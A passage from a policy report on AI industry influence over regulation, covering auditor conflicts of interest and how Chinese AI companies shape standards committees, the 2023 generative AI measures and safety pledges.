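Neither rule on shares clearly covers holdings in a rival. A former OpenAI researcher who still owned OpenAI shares could lead an audit of Anthropic and profit if a harsh report drove customers to OpenAI. Brundage and colleagues would require lead auditors to disclose indirect conflicts, but barring them from holding shares in any frontier developer would be safer. That rule would have been harder to apply in January, when Anthropic was private and former staff could not easily sell. Anthropic's shares now trade publicly, so owners can sell once the restrictions from the listing expire, but OpenAI's are still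 harder to sell.

An auditor that owns no shares in its clients may still depend on their fees. In other industries, a common warning level is one client providing 10% or 15% of a firm's annual fees. A firm that audited only frontier developers would need at least seven equal clients to stay below 15%, and ten to stay at 10%. Only six companies signed the White House accord, and one of them, Nvidia, mainly sells chips. Brundage and colleagues accept that AI may need a higher limit. An auditor could instead take other work, as Accenture does, but it would then have to avoid selling advice to the companies it audits.

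Anthropic pays Accenture directly, an arrangement that Brundage and colleagues want the field to abandon. With a compulsory fund, no company could dismiss its auditor for an unwelcome report or shop around for a more lenient auditor. Auditors would still not be independent of the industry, since the money would come from a few companies.

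## Company researchers in Chinese policymaking and standard-setting

Chinese officials also depend on companies for technical knowledge, although they have far more power over those companies than American or European officials do. The main AI developers include the technology groups Alibaba, Baidu, Tencent and Huawei, and two younger firms that specialise in AI models, Zhipu and DeepSeek. These companies deal mostly with two state bodies. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) regulates the internet and writes most of the binding rules on AI. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology promotes the industry and oversees much of its standard-setting.

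### How company staff reach officials

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) knows how to control online content but has less expertise in the technical and legal details of AI. Sheehan (2024) found in *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations* that the CAC may consult more than a hundred experts from universities, think tanks and companies on one regulation, and that it asks some of them to draft parts of the text. It does not always publish their names.

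Many companies also belong to the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance, which four state bodies, including the CAC and the industry ministry, helped set up in 2017. A research institute under the ministry runs its secretariat. The alliance had 1,102 members in November 2024, and its mission includes supporting government decisions, according to *Standardization at China Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance (AIIA)* (2024), a report by SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards. In January 2020, when officials were considering rules on deepfakes, one of the alliance's committees asked companies to describe their software for making or detecting deepfakes and to send recommendations.

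A few founders meet the country's leaders. In January 2025 Premier Li Qiang invited DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, to comment on the draft of the government's annual report at a meeting. A month later Liang and the founders of Alibaba, Tencent and Huawei attended a meeting between President Xi Jinping and private entrepreneurs. Baidu's founder did not appear, and Baidu's shares fell. Some executives also sit in the national parliament. Lei Jun, the founder of Xiaomi, used his seat in 2025 to propose stricter laws on AI imitations of faces and voices.

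Companies and state laboratories share projects and people. In 2017 the government chose Baidu to lead a national deep learning laboratory with two universities. Zhou Bowen ran AI research at the online retailer JD.com and founded a start-up before becoming head of the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory. The AI company Zhipu grew out of Tsinghua University.

### Who sits on the standards committees

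The industry ministry created its own AI standards committee in late 2024. Press reports named members from 13 companies, so companies hold at least 13 of the 41 seats, or about 32%. Feng's *Baidu, Alibaba, Tencent execs among Big Tech members on new China AI*, published by a newspaper that Alibaba owns, lists 12 of these companies, including Baidu, Alibaba, Tencent, Huawei, Alibaba's financial affiliate Ant Group and the three state-owned telephone companies. TechNode's *China’s Ministry of Industry and Information Technology establishes AI Standardization Technical Committee* (2024) adds the robot maker Unitree. Neither report names anyone from Zhipu or DeepSeek.

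Most of the company members whose jobs the reports describe are not researchers. Alibaba and Huawei sent the heads of their standards departments, and Baidu sent a business manager, while Tencent sent the head of its AI laboratory.

| Committee | Who leads it | Company presence |
|---|---|---|
| Industry ministry's AI committee | An academician as chair, with deputies from state institutes, Peking University and the Shanghai AI Laboratory | At least 13 of 41 members |
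| National AI subcommittee | A ministry institute runs the secretariat | 62 expert members and 602 member organisations, with no published company share |
| National information technology committee, its parent | Six officials, one of them from the military's equipment department | Not clear from the leadership list |
| Industry ministry's humanoid robot committee | An official as chair | Four of the five deputy chairs |

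The ministry's founding plan for the AI committee reserved the deputy posts for experts from research institutes, but the ministry's humanoid robot committee has four deputy chairs from companies. SESEC's *List of Members of the First Standardization Technical Committee on Humanoid Robots* (2025) names the founders of two competing robot makers, Unitree and AgiBot, among them. The other two run government-backed innovation centres. In the parent committee, officials hold the chair and all five deputy posts, according to SESEC's *Composition Plan of the 5th National Technical Committee on Information Technology Standardization* (2026).

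Companies have a larger role in standard-setting than their seats on the main committees suggest, because working groups do the drafting. The national subcommittee had 27 working groups in 2025, according to SESEC's *China’s AI Policies, Regulations and Standards as of 2025* (2025). *Baidu, Huawei, and Alibaba to Spearhead China’s Effort to Draw Up LLM* (Liao, 2023) reports that in July 2023 the standards authorities chose the three companies, all of which sell large language models, to lead the first task force on national standards for testing such models. Foreign companies have contributed too. IBM's Chinese subsidiary is listed as a contributor to an official white paper that CSET, an American research centre, translated as *Artificial Intelligence Standardization White Paper* (2021).

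The national subcommittee also helps the industry and science ministries prepare policy documents, according to SESEC's *Plenary Meeting of SAC/TC28/SC42 for AI* (2024). A company engineer who joins to discuss test methods can therefore end up close to policy drafting.

### One rule from draft to final text

The CAC published draft rules for generative AI on 11 April 2023 and took comments until 10 May. The final version, the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, appeared on 10 July and was much easier on companies. The table draws on *Unveiling China’s Generative AI Regulation* (2023), which covers the draft, and *China’s Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services*, which covers the final text, both articles by the legal scholars Yirong Sun and Jingxian Zeng.

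| Subject | Draft | Final version | Who had publicly objected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Companies must guarantee that it is true, accurate, objective and diverse | Companies must take effective measures to improve it | Industry representatives and lawyers, who doubted that a guarantee was feasible |
| Security assessment | Every service | Only services that could sway public opinion or mobilise people | Seven Chinese scholars |
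| Research and internal use | Unclear | Exempt if the organisation offers no service to the public | Legal commentators |
| Illegal output | Prevent it from recurring within three months | Stop it, remove it, correct the model and report it, with no deadline | Nobody identified |
| Profiling users from what they type | Banned | No ban | Nobody identified |
| Fines | 10,000 to 100,000 yuan for serious breaches | None specific to these rules | Nobody identified |

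Sun and Zeng write that several changes "appear attributable" to feedback from companies such as Baidu, Xiaomi and SenseTime, and from legal experts and state research institutes. The evidence does not support a stronger claim, because the CAC did not publish the comments and the link has to be inferred from how closely the changes match what companies said in public.

The match is closest for training data. Nobody who trains a model on text from the open internet can guarantee that all of it is true. Companies were well placed to explain this, but independent lawyers made the same point. Outside experts raised other objections before companies did or at the same time. In DigiChina's *How will China’s Generative AI Regulations Shape the Future*, a forum at Stanford University, one contributor questioned whether the draft should cover research.

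Two other facts weaken the companies' claim to credit for the changes. The CAC approved the final text internally on 23 May, only 13 days after comments closed, so it had probably settled some of the changes in private consultations. Six other agencies signed the final version, including the industry and science ministries, which want the AI industry to grow. The 2021 rules on recommendation algorithms had similarly gained a clause against monopolies, which Sheehan attributes to the competition regulator, which had joined the CAC as a signatory.

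The companies did not get everything they wanted. Inspectors can now demand training data and algorithms, whereas the draft required only descriptions of them. The final version also kept the requirement that AI output uphold "core socialist values" and, on Sun and Zeng's reading, extended it to users.

Sheehan is more confident that companies influenced the earlier rules on deepfakes. Party documents had used that word, but technology companies persuaded regulators to adopt the milder term "deep synthesis". Even so, the regulation covers almost all AI-generated text, sound and images, including harmless content.

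Public anger also changed the recommendation rules, this time against the companies' interests. In September 2020 a widely shared magazine article described how delivery algorithms pushed couriers to work dangerously. The final rules require companies to protect the pay and rest of workers whose schedules an algorithm sets. Two companies, one of them Alibaba's Ele.me, controlled 98% of food delivery at the time.

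Much of a rule's practical effect depends on the technical standards that follow it. In 2024 the national cybersecurity standards committee (TC260) published requirements for applying the generative AI measures. A service must refuse at least 95% of the test questions it should not answer and no more than 5% of those it should. The committee turned the document into a national standard that took effect in November 2025. The standard is formally voluntary, but officials rely on such requirements when they review a new service. Changing one of these percentages by a few points could affect a developer more than most of the wording in the measures.

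### What the companies stand to gain

Market access is the companies' first commercial interest, because a chatbot that could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment before it opens to the public. A company that helps write the assessment's requirements learns early what its own products will have to meet. By 4 September 2023, three weeks after the measures took effect, eleven companies reportedly had approval.

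Taking part also helps with sales. Sheehan notes that certificates from state-linked bodies show a company where regulation is heading and help it sell to government buyers, though they do not fully protect it from the law. Small firms without staff to spare for committees miss both benefits.

State investment gives both companies and governments a further financial interest in policy. In March 2025 Zhipu raised funds from state-backed investors in Hangzhou, Zhuhai and Chengdu. Those cities now gain if Zhipu does well, so local officials may favour lenient treatment of the company even if its staff don't lobby for it. The industry ministry promotes AI and also oversees the committee that writes standards for AI risk, much as the US Atomic Energy Commission once both promoted and regulated nuclear power.

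### Capture when the state can punish

Chinese officials can hurt a company quickly and without going to court. In October 2020 Jack Ma, Alibaba's founder, criticised financial regulators in a speech. Ten days later the authorities halted the share sale of Ant Group, which would have been the largest in history. In April 2021 the competition regulator fined Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan.

The state can also punish a company for what its researchers do with their knowledge. In November 2021 a security engineer at Alibaba Cloud found a severe flaw in Log4j, a program used by websites around the world, and reported it to the American foundation that maintains it, as is normal practice. Chinese media reported that the industry ministry then suspended Alibaba Cloud from a partnership on cyber threats for six months because the company had not told the ministry promptly.

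This power reduces the risk that companies openly defeat a rule that leaders care about, but it does not make their advice more reliable. Staff who fear punishment may tell officials what they want to hear or withhold bad test results. Officials may also favour a national champion because it serves the state's ambitions, which Wei and colleagues would count as capture only if industry had influenced the decision. Outsiders can seldom tell whether it did, because China has no equivalent of the published comments, sworn hearings and court records that expose some company influence in the United States.

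Employees of Chinese AI labs rarely speak out about safety. Chinese technology workers have protested publicly about long hours, notably in a 2019 online campaign, but no Chinese lab researcher has become known for resigning over safety as Jacob Coxon did. Their silence is weak evidence about their views, because speaking out is riskier in China, and even in America many lab staff who did not sign *Pacing the Frontier* may have been worried.

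### Warnings, pledges and dialogues

Chinese company researchers sometimes warn about AI in public. In November 2025 Chen Deli, a senior researcher at DeepSeek, told a state-backed internet conference that he was optimistic about the technology but pessimistic about its effect on society. He expected AI to take over most human work within 10 to 20 years and said technology companies should act as society's defenders. The speech did DeepSeek little harm, since it proposed no rule for the company and matched the government's own concern about jobs. According to Colville's *How China Thinks About AI Safety* (2024), officials had been taking the larger dangers more seriously for some time.

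Zhipu was the only Chinese company among the first 16 signatories of the safety commitments that governments and developers agreed in Seoul in May 2024. Signatories promised to publish the level of risk they would consider intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep the risk below that level. In December 2025, METR counted twelve companies with published safety policies, none of them Chinese.

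In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Baidu, Tencent, Huawei, DeepSeek and Zhipu, signed commitments under the industry alliance. They promised to test models for dangers by attacking them, keep data and infrastructure secure, be more open about what their models can do, and research frontier risks. The commitments resemble Western ones but do not require a company to stop at any level of risk. The Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security", so a company that filters illegal content but does little about loss of control can honestly say it has kept its promise.

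In July 2025 the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety, published the most detailed Chinese framework for managing AI risk. It sets "red lines" that no model should cross and "yellow lines" that should trigger extra safeguards. The laboratory tested Chinese and American models and concluded that none had crossed a red line. It also builds its own models, so its assessment is not fully independent. Its director, Zhou Bowen, is a deputy chair of the industry ministry's AI committee, which gives the framework a possible route into official standards.

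Company researchers also attend unofficial meetings with foreign scientists. In March 2024 Zhipu's chief executive, Zhang Peng, and ByteDance's head of research, Li Hang, joined Hinton and Bengio in Beijing to sign a statement that no AI system should copy or improve itself without human approval. Huang Tiejun of Peking University, now another deputy chair of the ministry's committee, also signed it. The state can limit such contact. In early 2025 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that the authorities had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid travelling to the United States. A foreign official who meets a Chinese lab researcher abroad should therefore assume that the state has at least not objected to the trip.

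### Co-authors or instruments

Scholars disagree about how much influence the companies have. Sheehan rejects the idea that China's leaders simply dictate AI rules. He writes that mid-level officials, academics, journalists and company policy researchers all help shape them, and that companies lobby much as they do elsewhere.

Margaret Pearson, Meg Rithmire and Kellee Tsai argue in *Party-State Capitalism in China* (2021) that the party has extended its control over private companies through party cells, state shareholdings and pressure to show loyalty, which blurs the line between public and private business. On this view, a company on a standards committee would be carrying out state policy as much as shaping it. SESEC's *MIIT/TC01 AI Convened Second Plenary Meeting of 2025* describes a meeting that fits this view, at which the chief engineer of the Ministry of Industry and Information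 Technology told more than 500 participants to use standards to drive technological progress.

Each reading seems right about a different part of the 2023 measures. Every concession that companies might claim credit for made the rules cheaper or easier to follow, which the industry ministry also wanted. The requirements stayed on political content, where companies' interest in lower costs conflicted with the party's aims. Companies' technical advice therefore seems to have the most influence when part of the state already wants the same thing.
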